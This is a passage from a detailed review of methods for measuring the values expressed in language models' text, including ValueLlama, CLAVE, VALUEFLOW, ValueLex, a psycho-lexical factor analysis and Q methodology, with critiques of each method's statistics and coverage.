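Ye and colleagues adapted the two tasks to measure the values of whoever wrote a text. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, first splits the text into chunks of about 250 tokens (a little under 200 English words). A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study, then rewrites each chunk as a list of perceptions. A perception is a self-contained, indivisible statement that expresses something the author values. In the example in their prompt, a blogger describes the first day of preparation for religious vows. The model should leave out the date and other plain facts and return two perceptions, one about the blogger's happiness at meeting old classmates and one about their appreciation for a professor's teaching.

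Next, the judge model receives one perception and the name of one value. Ye and colleagues made this judge, ValueLlama, by training Llama 3 8B further on relevance and valence. It first gives a probability that the perception is relevant to the value. It then divides its probability between "support", "oppose" and "either", where "either" means that it would need more context. The score is

w = p(support) − p(oppose)

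if the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the valence comes out as "support" or "oppose". Otherwise the value is unmeasured for that perception, which means that the score is missing and not zero. The text's score for the value is the average over the perceptions that do have one.

Suppose a user wants to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and a researcher scores the assistant's reply for "security". The perceptions and probabilities in this example are invented.

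| Perception | p(relevant) | p(support) | p(oppose) | p(either) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting without six months of savings would be reckless | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.7 |
| A guaranteed salary is not worth years of boredom | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| A bakery makes a neighbourhood friendlier | 0.10 | – | – | – | Unmeasured |

The reply's score for security is (0.7 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.1.

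### What the average leaves out

The reply contains one firm point for security and one against it, but the average score of 0.1 suggests that the assistant hardly cares about security either way. Two vague remarks that each scored 0.1 would have the same average.

In real data, too, many perceptions point the opposite way from their model's average. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions for each value, such as whether to follow your own vision for a project or conform to the team's plan, and collected answers from 17 models. Every model with a score for conformity had a negative average, yet 634 of the 2,232 perceptions with a score for that value (28%) supported conformity. For tradition, 42% of the perceptions opposed their model's average.

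The average also doesn't reflect how often a value comes up. One perception that scores 0.7 in a long text gives the same average as fifty that each score 0.7. In the same set of answers, 7,188 of the scored perceptions concerned achievement and only 201 concerned power, but the final profile gives one number for each. Frequency tables like Huang and colleagues' show how often a value appears but not how far the text supports or opposes it. A researcher can avoid both problems by reporting the number of perceptions for and against each value along with the average. Sorensen and colleagues did something similar for actions by measuring how evenly Kaleido's final judgement was divided between the possible answers. It was more divided for situations that other researchers had classed as ambiguous or controversial.

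A score is the difference between two probabilities, so its size measures how confident the judge is about the direction, not how strongly the writer feels. "I quite like a tidy desk" could score 0.95 for orderliness because its meaning is clear, while a furious but sarcastic complaint about mess might score 0.4. Ye and colleagues define the output of value measurement as the relative importance of each value, but their formula doesn't quite measure that.

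### How accurate the judge is

Ye and colleagues trained ValueLlama on ValuePrism and ValueBench, a collection of about 2,000 items from 44 psychological questionnaires that measure 453 values. To test it on unfamiliar values, they kept 50 of the 453 values and 200 associated items out of the training data, and made sure that the 50 weren't in ValuePrism either. They gave all three judges the same prompt, without examples.

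| Judge | Relevance | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| ValueLlama | 90.0% | 91.5% |

This is reasonable evidence that a judge can handle a value it has not seen in training, though it is weaker than the results suggest. Of the 200 items, 146 support their value, so a judge that always answered "support" would get 73% of the valence labels right. ValueLlama's lead over GPT-4 Turbo on valence is only eight items. ValueLlama had also trained on other questionnaires with the same prompt, while the format was unfamiliar to the other two judges. Leaving out a value's name also doesn't remove its near-synonyms from the training data. Ye and colleagues treat "uncertainty avoidance" from one questionnaire and "discomfort with ambiguity" from another as related values, so training on one would help a judge with the other.

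The relevance figures also need discounting. An accuracy of 79.8% can't come from 200 yes-or-no answers, but it can come from 319 correct out of 400, so the test probably added 200 irrelevant items to the 200 relevant ones. In the training data, Ye and colleagues drew the irrelevant pairs at random, and most random pairs are easy to reject. It is much harder to tell whether a sentence about a loyal friend is relevant to "conformity".

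As with coding by Schwartz's list, mistakes about relevance matter more when a value is rare. The judge can then accept more irrelevant perceptions than relevant ones, and any irrelevant ones it doesn't mark "either" go into the average.

Psychologists also write each questionnaire item to express a single value, as in "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities". An assistant's reply may list considerations on both sides, report what other people think and recommend nothing. Parsing a reply into perceptions makes it more like a questionnaire, but the parser makes mistakes. Four graduate students with training in psychology reviewed 88 perceptions from 20 blog passages. On average they agreed that 89.7% were value-laden and described the author accurately, and that 87.8% made sense without their context. They also judged that the parser had found 93.8% of the perceptions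 it should have. If errors at each stage were independent, about 74% of perceptions would get through parsing, relevance and valence without a mistake (0.897 × 0.90 × 0.915). This estimate is rough because it combines results from blogs and questionnaires, and neither involved replies from an assistant.

### Teaching a judge a new set of values

A more direct test is to have people label language models' replies and compare a judge's answers with theirs. In *CLAVE*, Yao, Yi and Xie (2024) built a dataset for this and a method for adapting a judge to a new set of values. Their method combines a large general model with a small one. They argue that large models handle varied wording well but tend to interpret a value differently than intended, whereas small models learn the intended meaning from labels but make mistakes when the wording changes.

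The large model first reads batches of labeled examples and writes general reasons for the labels, which Yao and colleagues call value concepts. One concept is "Discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions", which indicates support for security. A clustering step merges concepts that mean nearly the same thing. When a new text arrives, the large model names the concepts in it and a search finds the closest ones on the list. If none is close enough, the new concepts stay as they are. The small model then receives the text, the definition of the value and the resulting concepts, and labels the text as adhering to the value, opposing it or unrelated to it. A reply that discourages a user from burning down their house for the insurance shares few words with a refusal to help someone join a terrorist organisation, but both lead to the same concept.

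According to the paper's abstract, this takes fewer than 100 human labels per value. But the main training set has up to 100 for each possible answer, or 2,463 labels for Schwartz's ten values, which is about 246 per value. Yao and colleagues also tried smaller training sets, and CLAVE's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was largest with 10 or 20 examples. A few hundred labels is still a modest number for one new value, but scoring 300 values would take tens of thousands.

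The table shows accuracy on Schwartz's values. The altered texts have new wording or a small edit that reverses the correct answer. The last column uses replies from a different dataset.

| Judge | Original texts | Altered texts | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with a plain prompt | 53.8% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Kaleido | 35.4% | 50.6% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 70.9% | 76.2% |
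| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 75.3% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Three crowd workers combined | 60.2% | 68.7% | 88.9% |

Kaleido's accuracy was more than 80% on questionnaire items but only 35.4% on replies, where guessing at random among three answers would give about 33%. Besides using different texts, the second test adds "unrelated" as a third answer, and most of its questions are meant to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, accuracy on questionnaire items is a poor guide to accuracy on replies. Neither study reports the corresponding figure for ValueLlama.

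The crowd workers' result shows how much the correct answer depends on who labels the data. Yao and colleagues hired annotators, including students of psychology and sociology, to produce the reference labels, and the crowd workers matched those labels on only 60.2% of the original texts. A fine-tuned judge that reaches 75% has probably learned some of the annotators' conventions as well as the values. That is useful to a team that wants its own definitions applied consistently, but labels from another team's annotators might have produced a different judge.

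Adaptation can also fail to carry over to new kinds of text. Yao and colleagues ran the same tests with moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five areas such as care and loyalty. CLAVE with Mistral-7B fell from 67.6% on the original texts, which were paragraphs written by language models, to 35.3% on short stories about people's actions. Kaleido, which did very badly on the original texts, got 64.8% on the stories, perhaps because they resemble the everyday situations it was trained on. *CLAVE* describes its method as the best or comparable on every test, which isn't true of this one.

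*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) has since adopted CLAVE to score models' open-ended replies. Other researchers write the definition into a prompt. The judge in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reads a whole reply and the definition of one of Schwartz's values, then chooses one of five labels, of which the first is "Strongly Opposes" and the middle one is "Neutral". The prompt instructs it to look at intentions and actions and not to rely on phrases such as "I value". This method needs no training data and grades the strength of a value as well as its direction, but it depends on the judge distinguishing consistently between "somewhat" and "strongly".

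### Scoring how strongly a text expresses a value

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges have that stable sense. Several language models rated 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, scoring how strongly each text opposes or supports the value from −10 to 10. For the same text and value, the highest and lowest ratings were 7.1 points apart on average. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative.

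The models agreed much better when they only had to compare texts. Kim and colleagues therefore built a database of reference texts, again with 10,000 for each value. Language models repeatedly ranked small groups of these, usually pairs, by how strongly they support the value. A Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of more than two items, then turned the rankings into a strength θ for each text. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the top text from the whole group, then the next from those left, and so on. The probability of a ranking π of k texts is

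P(π) = ∏ⱼ exp(θ_πⱼ) / Σ_{l≥j} exp(θ_πₗ)

where πⱼ is the text in position j, and j runs from 1 to k.

To score a new reply, the judge ranks it alongside five reference texts that range from strong opposition to strong support, and does this three times with different texts. The strengths of the reference texts stay fixed, and the procedure finds the reply strength that makes the observed rankings most probable. Suppose there are only two reference texts, with strengths of 1 and −1, and the judge places the reply between them. That ranking has a 49% probability if the reply's strength is 0 and only 25% if it is 2, so the estimate will be close to 0. A final step converts the strength to the scale from −10 to 10.

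This table compares the two approaches in Kim and colleagues' tests. The last two rows use labels from ValueNet, a dataset in which people marked whether short texts support or oppose a value.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Models disagree on positive or negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
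| Direction matches human label | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Order of two texts matches human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking makes the judges more consistent but improves their agreement with people less, and judges still disagree about the direction for nearly a third of the texts. In a separate study with 25 evaluators, the scores in the database differed from people's ratings by an average of 1.4 points on the 20-point scale, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for direct ratings by four language models.

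Kim and colleagues used the scores to measure how much ten models change their answers when prompted to value something more or less strongly. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, especially when prompted to reject a value such as benevolence, while Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 and Gemma 3 changed a lot in both directions. A method that only records whether a value is present could not have shown this difference in degree. These models are now old, and Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own result deserves some caution.

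The method scores each value separately by placing a reply among reference texts for that value, so a reply that scores 5 for security and 3 for hedonism doesn't necessarily put security first. Kim and colleagues state this limit explicitly. The scores can show whether one model expresses more security than another, but they can't directly provide the ranking of a model's values that Schwartz's definition requires. The method is also less open than ValueLlama, which needs only a value's name, because the judge can't score a new value without a collection of texts ranked for it.

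### What remains closed

A name alone may not be enough, though. ValueLlama's prompts contain the perception and the value's name but no definition. Schwartz uses "face" to mean a person's public image, but the prompt doesn't specify that meaning. If two theories define "achievement" differently, ValueLlama will still give a perception the same score for both. CLAVE and the prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* avoid this by including a definition.

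The judge's training also limits which values it can recognise. ValueLlama was trained on questionnaires written for people and on GPT-4's output about everyday situations, and Ye and colleagues tested it on language models only in English. A researcher could ask it to score "architectural clarity", one of the rare labels from Claude's conversations, and would get a number whether or not the judge could recognise that value. The safest course is to test the judge first on a few dozen sentences written to support, oppose or have nothing to do with the new value, and on some real replies that people have labeled.

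Someone still has to choose the values. In Ye and colleagues' study of 17 models, this choice affected the texts as well as the scores, because GPT-4o wrote the questions to bring out the values on their list. The list doesn't include humour, so none of the questions were designed to elicit it, and the study had no humour score for any jokes the models made anyway.

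## Deriving new value dimensions from model text

Researchers can compute a list of values from what models write instead of choosing one themselves. Each derived dimension is a group of values whose scores vary together across many models.

### The psycho-lexical approach

The method comes from research on personality. Its premise, called the psycho-lexical hypothesis, is that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most, so a dictionary contains a rough inventory of those differences. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, trace the idea to the early twentieth century. They describe four steps that most such studies of human values follow:

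1. Researchers collect words for values, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses.
2. They remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people use.
3. People rate themselves or others on the remaining words.
4. A statistical method finds groups of words whose ratings vary together.

Psychologists have used the lexical method to derive values for Estonian and Romanian, among other languages. Schwartz instead started with a theory and then tested it on survey answers. The lexical method is less likely to miss a value that one theorist overlooked, but it can miss values that have no common word.

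Applying the hypothesis to language models further assumes that words people coined to describe each other, such as "generous", also capture how models differ from one another. They may not, because models learned these words from human writing, and their vocabulary reflects what mattered to the people who wrote it.

### How principal component analysis works

The usual method for the fourth step is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few new ones. Suppose a researcher scores many models on caution, playfulness, accuracy and logic, and rescales the scores for each value to have a variance (a measure of how much the models differ) of 1. Caution and playfulness have a correlation of −0.8, accuracy and logic have a correlation of 0.6, and the other pairs are uncorrelated.

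The first component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. In this example it is (caution − playfulness) / √2, which has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 2 = 1.8. The second component is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Here it is (accuracy + logic) / √2, with a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 2 = 1.6.

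The table gives the loadings, which are the correlations between each value and each component.

| Value | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.95 | 0 |
| Playfulness | −0.95 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.89 |
| Logic | 0 | 0.89 |
| Variance of the component | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The four values have a total variance of 4, so these two components account for 85% of it. The other two components, with variances of 0.4 and 0.2, account for the rest. To decide how many components to keep, researchers often plot the variances from largest to smallest and look for the point where the curve flattens.

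The researcher still has to name the components. The first might be called "restraint", but its sign is arbitrary, so reversing it and calling it "spontaneity" would be equally correct. The components also describe only how models differ. If every model were equally helpful, helpfulness would have no variance and couldn't contribute to any dimension, however often it appeared in the replies.

### ValueLex: asking models to list their values

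Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, applied the lexical idea to more than 30 language models. In their method, ValueLex, they asked the models directly about their values, using 15 prompts with similar meanings, such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They created 525 respondents by running each model with different settings, including temperature, which controls how random its output is. The answers contained 43,884 words, which they reduced to 197 unique terms.

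They then used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to find words that tended to appear in the same answers. A clustering step grouped words with similar meanings, and GPT-4 named the groups. This produced three dimensions, each with two parts:

| Dimension | Parts | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent, user-oriented | Accuracy, knowledge, helpful, informative |
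| Character | Social, idealistic | Empathy, friendliness, altruism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional, ethical | Confidentiality, explainability, unbiased, justice |

The result was different for models trained only to predict text. From 183 such respondents, Biedma and colleagues obtained 564 unique words and four dimensions that resembled the ends of Schwartz's two axes. In one example, a LLaMA model listed family, happiness, work, money, health and faith. Tulu 2, which had been trained to follow instructions, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect.

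Biedma and colleagues conclude that training as an assistant shifts a model's values. But the second list reads like a company's code of conduct, and a model could have learned to describe itself that way without changing the advice it gives. Self-descriptions can't show which explanation is right. In a less direct test, models completed 50 sentence openings such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 scored the results on each dimension. Models trained as assistants scored highest on competence, while the others were neutral. That neutral score may mean only that the other models' completions contained few values; one, for example, continued a sentence that began with "I" by asking about upgrading its computer memory.

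Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex for questioning models directly, which invites flattering answers, as it does with people. They compared its words with Schwartz's ten values and found none close enough to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. When they asked models for practical advice instead, all three values appeared in the answers, for example in encouragement to take a challenging course for the sake of a career. The result depends partly on how closely a word must match a value. ValueLex includes "freedom", which many readers would count as self-direction, and Biedma and colleagues themselves place achievement within competence.

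Changing the temperature is also a weak way to create different respondents, because it makes a model's answers more varied without giving it a different outlook. Another problem is that words in the same answer don't necessarily name values that vary together. A model that lists five words may leave out "transparency" because it has already written "honesty", so two closely related values might rarely appear together.

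Ye and colleagues tested this by mapping the ValueLex words to Schwartz's values. The resulting correlations mostly contradicted his circle, and the researchers take this as evidence that the method is invalid. Their argument is weak because it uses Schwartz's circle as the standard for a method that was built because models may not follow that circle.

Despite these doubts, *Value Compass Benchmarks* offers the three ValueLex dimensions as one of its ready-made lists for scoring models. The dimensions were originally a finding, but a researcher who uses them as a fixed list cannot discover a fourth.

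### The Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach

Ye and colleagues analyzed longer answers instead of asking direct questions. They collected text from four sources and split it into perceptions, the short value-laden statements used in their earlier scoring method. Kaleido, the model trained on GPT-4's lists of relevant values, then identified the values behind each perception. For example, it labeled "acting generously by giving found money to a police officer" with "honesty" and "altruism".

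One source was ValueLex, whose words needed no further labelling. The others were answers to ValueBench questions, answers from Ye and colleagues' earlier study, and BeaverTails, an AI safety dataset.

| Source | Value annotations | Unique labels | Annotations per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueBench | 37,526 | 330 | 114 |
| Earlier study | 62,762 | 361 | 174 |
| ValueLex | 5,151 | 745 | 7 |
| BeaverTails | 21,968 | 395 | 56 |
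| All, with shared labels counted once | 127,407 | 1,183 | 108 |

A filter then removed the less frequent label from each pair that was too similar in wording or meaning. For example, it removed "health" and kept "well-being". This reduced the 1,183 labels to 123.

So that scores could vary, Ye and colleagues paired each of 33 models with each of 21 prompts that told the model what to value, making 693 test subjects. A language model wrote one question for each of the 123 values, usually a dilemma a user might want advice on. Every subject answered every question, giving 85,239 answers, and the scoring method measured all 123 values across them. Principal component analysis of the scores gave a curve that flattened at the fifth or sixth component. Ye and colleagues kept five components because these were reliable.

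They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the values in a group give similar results. If the values have equal variances, the formula is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of values in the group and r̄ is their average correlation. The last column of the table shows the average correlation that each published alpha implies.

| Factor | Values | Sample loadings | Alpha | Implied correlation |
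|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity 0.89, teamwork 0.87, equality 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism 0.71, order 0.69, prudence 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, proactivity 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

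All five alphas exceed 0.7, the usual threshold in psychology. The large differences between them come mainly from the number of values. Social responsibility has a much higher alpha than rationality, but the implied correlations are similar.

The alphas are probably somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues removed values that loaded unclearly or lowered a factor's reliability. The five factors contain only 92 of the 123 values. Alphas calculated from subjects whose data were not used to select the values would be a fairer measure.

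Among the new factors, Ye and colleagues report a correlation of −0.55 between risk-taking and rule-following, and weaker negative correlations between risk-taking and both rationality (−0.15) and social responsibility (−0.10). The correlation with rule-following is evidence against Biedma and colleagues' earlier conclusion that models' values, unlike people's, don't inherently conflict.

The two systems also group the same or similar words differently:

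| Value | ValueLex dimension | Factor in the newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Social responsibility |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-following |
| Reliability | Competence | Rule-following |
| Empathy | Character | Social responsibility |
| Transparency | Integrity | Social responsibility |

Two studies of mostly similar models thus disagree about which values belong together. They used different methods, so one could be right and the other wrong, but neither set of dimensions has been replicated as much as Schwartz's. Ye and colleagues report that their factors fit models' scores and predict safety better than his values, but this doesn't show that the same factors would appear in other models.

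### How much the results depend on older lists

The five factors are less independent of Schwartz's theory than they appear, because 19 of the 21 prompts each expressed one of his 19 refined values. The prompt for stimulation, for example, described an assistant that wants an exciting life and all sorts of new experiences. These 19 prompts produced 627 of the 693 subjects, or 90%. The other two prompts were the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant" and one about animal welfare.

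Prompts like these can create a dimension. Suppose "adventure" and "thrill-seeking" are uncorrelated in ordinary models and each has a variance of 1. If prompts raise both scores by 3 points in a fifth of the subjects, they add 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44 to each variance and to the covariance. The correlation rises from 0 to 1.44 / 2.44 = 0.59. Principal component analysis would then group the two values, although the correlation came entirely from the prompts.

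Ye and colleagues scored the same subjects on the factors and on Schwartz's values, and found that the two systems resemble each other. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and about 0.6 with both self-direction and stimulation, so it looks much like Schwartz's axis from conservation to openness to change. Self-competence correlates at 0.66 with achievement, and social responsibility at 0.65 with benevolence. This similarity may reflect real properties of the models or come from the prompts.

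Rationality is the main exception, since its strongest correlation is only 0.47, with universalism. Ye and colleagues connect this to the tendency of models to be more rational than people, but a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so it can't show that models are especially rational. The weak correlation does suggest that objectivity and logic vary in a way that Schwartz's list doesn't capture well. Since none of the 19 prompts mentioned them either, rationality is the best candidate for a dimension that the method discovered.

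Ye and colleagues had reason to use the prompts, since 33 ordinary models were too few to reliably estimate the correlations between 123 values, and companies often instruct models to play a role. Replacing the 19 prompts with instructions from real products, such as a tutor or a travel agent, would test whether the same five factors appear.

The labels also depended on existing questionnaires and theories, which supplied the questions for both ValueBench and the earlier study. When Kaleido labeled the answers, it used only 330 labels for the 37,526 annotations of ValueBench, although its training data had about 4,200 names for values. In the sample counts that Ye and colleagues show, "autonomy" and "well-being" each appear more than 14,000 times. If these are the full counts, these two labels account for 23% of all the annotations.

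The ValueLex words were much more varied. Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex for its direct questions, but its words include 745 of the 1,183 unique labels (63%) before filtering. Few of the rarer words probably survived, because the filter preferred frequent labels and ValueLex supplied only 4% of the annotations. The final list therefore mostly reflects the values that Kaleido tends to output.

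### Consistency between two sets of prompts

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a model gets a similar profile when the questions change. They scored 17 models on the five factors twice, once with questions meant to reveal values and once with prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies. The correlation between a model's two sets of scores averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.19 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 0.99 for Llama-2-7b. Fourteen of the 17 correlations were above 0.88.

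Each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, so a single factor can produce most of it. Suppose one model scores 0.8 for social responsibility, −0.5 for risk-taking, 0.6 for rule-following, 0.4 for self-competence and 0.7 for rationality. Another scores 0.7, −0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 on the same factors. The two profiles have a correlation of 0.97 because both models score low on risk-taking, even though only the first scores self-competence well below rationality. If most assistants share that pattern, a high correlation doesn't show that the method can tell one model from another. Ye and colleagues could test this by comparing each model's first profile with the second profiles of other models.

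Their finding that more consistent models are safer is also fragile. The correlation between consistency and a safety score is 0.73 across the 17 models, but it is about zero without the three least consistent ones, which also had the three lowest safety scores.

### Fixed statements and derived viewpoints

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) takes a middle course by keeping the statements fixed and deriving the ways people and models prioritise them. The researchers contrast this with ValueLex, whose vocabulary comes from models. They wanted people and models to respond to the same material so that they could compare the results directly.

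The study used Q methodology, in which each participant sorts a set of statements into columns of fixed sizes. The 140 statements were about morality, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status." Participants placed eight statements in the highest column (+4), 12 in the next, 28 in the middle and eight in the lowest (−4). The fixed sizes prevented them from giving every admirable statement the top score, as they could have on a rating scale.

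The analysis then finds correlations between participants instead of between statements. If a group of people sort the statements in much the same way, principal component analysis combines their sorts into one typical viewpoint. From 35 people, Zheng and colleagues derived three:

| Viewpoint | People who define it | A statement at +4 | A statement at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | Respecting someone includes respecting their right to say no | Protecting civil liberties is a core task of a just society |
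| Civic Decency | 8 | People should be free to choose their own way of life | Protecting people from physical harm is important, even at personal sacrifice |
| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | A good society doesn't leave vulnerable people to suffer alone | Governments should not tightly control the information citizens can access |

The names don't fit the statements well. In "Liberty & Accountability", freedom of information and accountability for unjust benefits rank near the bottom, while comforting friends and helping people who struggle rank high. The statements ranked high in "Civic Decency" are mostly about personal freedom. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, the name "Liberty & Accountability" may describe the wrong end of its scale. Readers who see only the names would misunderstand what these people prioritise.

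The three viewpoints changed little when Zheng and colleagues left out one person at a time, although one omission lowered the correlation with the original third viewpoint to 0.75. This check doesn't test whether another 35 people would produce the same three viewpoints. The participants came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were under 35 years old.

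The choice of statements also limits what the analysis can find. Zheng and colleagues organised them around Schwartz's 19 values, but 42 of the 140 statements belong to universalism–concern, which covers justice and the welfare of all people. Hedonism has one statement. Stimulation, humility and power–resources have none, so a participant who lives for excitement, for example, could not express it.

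Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program used the rankings to place the statements in the nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total. GPT-5.1's repeated sorts had an average correlation of only 0.47 at the lower temperature. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave identical sorts every time, even at the higher temperature. That could reflect firm priorities or a fixed habit, such as following the order of the statements in the prompt.

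To compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues derived three components from each model's ten sorts and measured how closely the components' arrangement of the statements matched that of the human viewpoints. The highest score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. They couldn't calculate a score for the two Qwen models because each model's sorts were identical, which left no variation to analyse.

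A deeper problem with this comparison is that the human components come from disagreements between 35 people, while a model's components come from differences between runs of the same model, which may be mostly random. A model that agreed perfectly with one human viewpoint in every run would have no score. Averaging a model's sorts and comparing the result with each viewpoint is more informative. By that measure, the best match for any model had a correlation of 0.33, and the median was 0.14.

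Even the averages may depend on how the task is worded. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. Given how much the model's individual runs vary, averages of three runs, the number used per prompt, should correlate at about 0.7 if the wording made no difference. The fixed statements let people and models respond to the same material, but for this model the wording of the instructions affected how it ranked them more than chance did.

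## How much of the value-laden content each method covers

A method can only analyze the values it detects. Developers of open-vocabulary methods often say that better coverage is the main advantage of these methods, but few studies have measured it.

### A test on 512 conversations

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct comparison as part of their work on the five factors. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and language models. Its creators had sorted the conversations into 20 types, and Ye and colleagues picked four that seemed likely to involve values: describing characters, improving business strategies and products, discussing toxic behaviour across different identities, and writing short sentences for job roles. They drew 512 random conversations from these types, split them into perceptions and had a judge model detect the relevant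 values.

At least one of Schwartz's ten values was relevant in 93% of the conversations. With the 123 labels that Ye and colleagues derived from models' text, every conversation had at least six relevant values, and the average was 47.6.

The longer list had a large built-in advantage. Suppose a judge model ignored the text and marked each value as relevant 5% of the time at random. It would mark at least one value in 40% of conversations with a list of ten values (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and in 99.8% with a list of 123.

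The average of 47.6 is 39% of the whole list, which also suggests that the judge was permissive. Some matches are near-duplicates, because the list has separate entries for "timeliness" and "punctuality", and for "legality", "law-abiding behavior" and "rule-following". Others may be false positives, which accumulate when a judge checks every label against every perception. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of irrelevant pairs, a label that applies to none of ten perceptions still has an 18% chance of being marked. Across 123 such labels, that would produce more than 20 false matches in one conversation.

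Using free extraction, the judge model in Huang and colleagues' study named an average of 4.0 values per conversation, about a twelfth as many. The conversations were different, and that count includes only the assistant's values. But the main reason for the gap is probably that a judge asked to name values lists the few that stand out, while a judge that goes through 123 labels can accept anything loosely related. The first judge probably misses some values, and the second probably marks some that aren't there.

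The 93% for Schwartz's values could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the scoring method gives the judge only a value's name. Schwartz's universalism includes equality and justice, but the judge may not match the word "universalism" to a complaint about unfair treatment. The list of 123 doesn't have this problem because "equality" and "justice" are separate entries.

The figure could be too high because Ye and colleagues left out purely task-oriented conversations, such as those about software errors, which Schwartz's list probably covers least well. They also counted a conversation as covered if it had a single match, so a reply that makes ten value-laden points would count even if Schwartz's list covered only one of them. A better measure would be the share of points covered.

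### Matching the extracted labels to human lists

Huang and colleagues compared lists instead of testing them on text. In their preprint, they write that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists seems to have an equivalent among the extracted labels. They dropped the "seems" in the later conference version.

Such matches are easy to find because there are 3,307 extracted labels, about 72 for each of the 46 human values (Schwartz's ten and Rokeach's 36). A label also needs to appear in only a handful of conversations to be on the list. The mapping is therefore good evidence that Claude at least occasionally expressed something like each human value, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's values a human list could cover.

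The human lists do much worse in that direction because practical and epistemic values made up 53.6% of all mentions but are less prominent in those lists.

The share of the 53.6% that Schwartz's list misses depends on how loosely one matches labels to its values. Biedma and colleagues see achievement and power reflected in their Competence dimension, which includes "accuracy" and "efficiency". If such loose matches count, many practical and epistemic labels would fit Schwartz's list. But Schwartz defines achievement as success by social standards, and an answer can be accurate without being a success in that sense.

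### Values or standards of good service?

How much each method covers also depends on how one defines a value. If "clarity" is only a standard of good service and not a value in Schwartz's sense, its absence from his list is not a gap in coverage.

The table shows how much this choice can change the result. It uses the shares from Huang and colleagues and assumes, generously, that Schwartz's list covers all the social, protective and personal values.

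| Practical and epistemic mentions that count as values | Share of those that fit Schwartz's list | Coverage of Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 46.4% |
| Half | None | 63.4% |
| All | Half | 73.2% |
| None | – | 100% |

The conversations and labels are the same in every row.

Some of Huang and colleagues' remarks support a narrower definition. They note that not all subjective conversations involve values, and that discussions of software often involve technical judgements that reflect preferences rather than deeper values. Yet their judge model found at least one value in 98.6% of the subjective conversations. In software development, its most common labels were helpfulness, thoroughness, clarity and technical excellence. Some of these labels probably reflect only preferences about code.

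However, some of the 53.6% reflects more than good service, because epistemic values such as "intellectual honesty" can conflict with what a user wants. An assistant that tells a student their essay is weak, when the student clearly hopes for praise, puts honesty ahead of the student's approval, which is the kind of trade-off Schwartz's definition requires.

Researchers could apply the same test to other labels. "Thoroughness" would more plausibly be a value if an assistant checked every step even when the user wanted a quick answer. If the assistant is thorough only when the user doesn't mind, the label describes its usual style.

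### What open vocabularies miss

A long list of words can also have gaps. Ye and colleagues found no match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism among the ValueLex words. They treated a value as missing if no word's embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.53 with the value's embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

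The criterion comes from Sorensen and colleagues' work on ValuePrism, which Ye and colleagues followed when they removed near-duplicate labels from their list. A criterion for near-duplicates is probably too strict for deciding that a value is absent.

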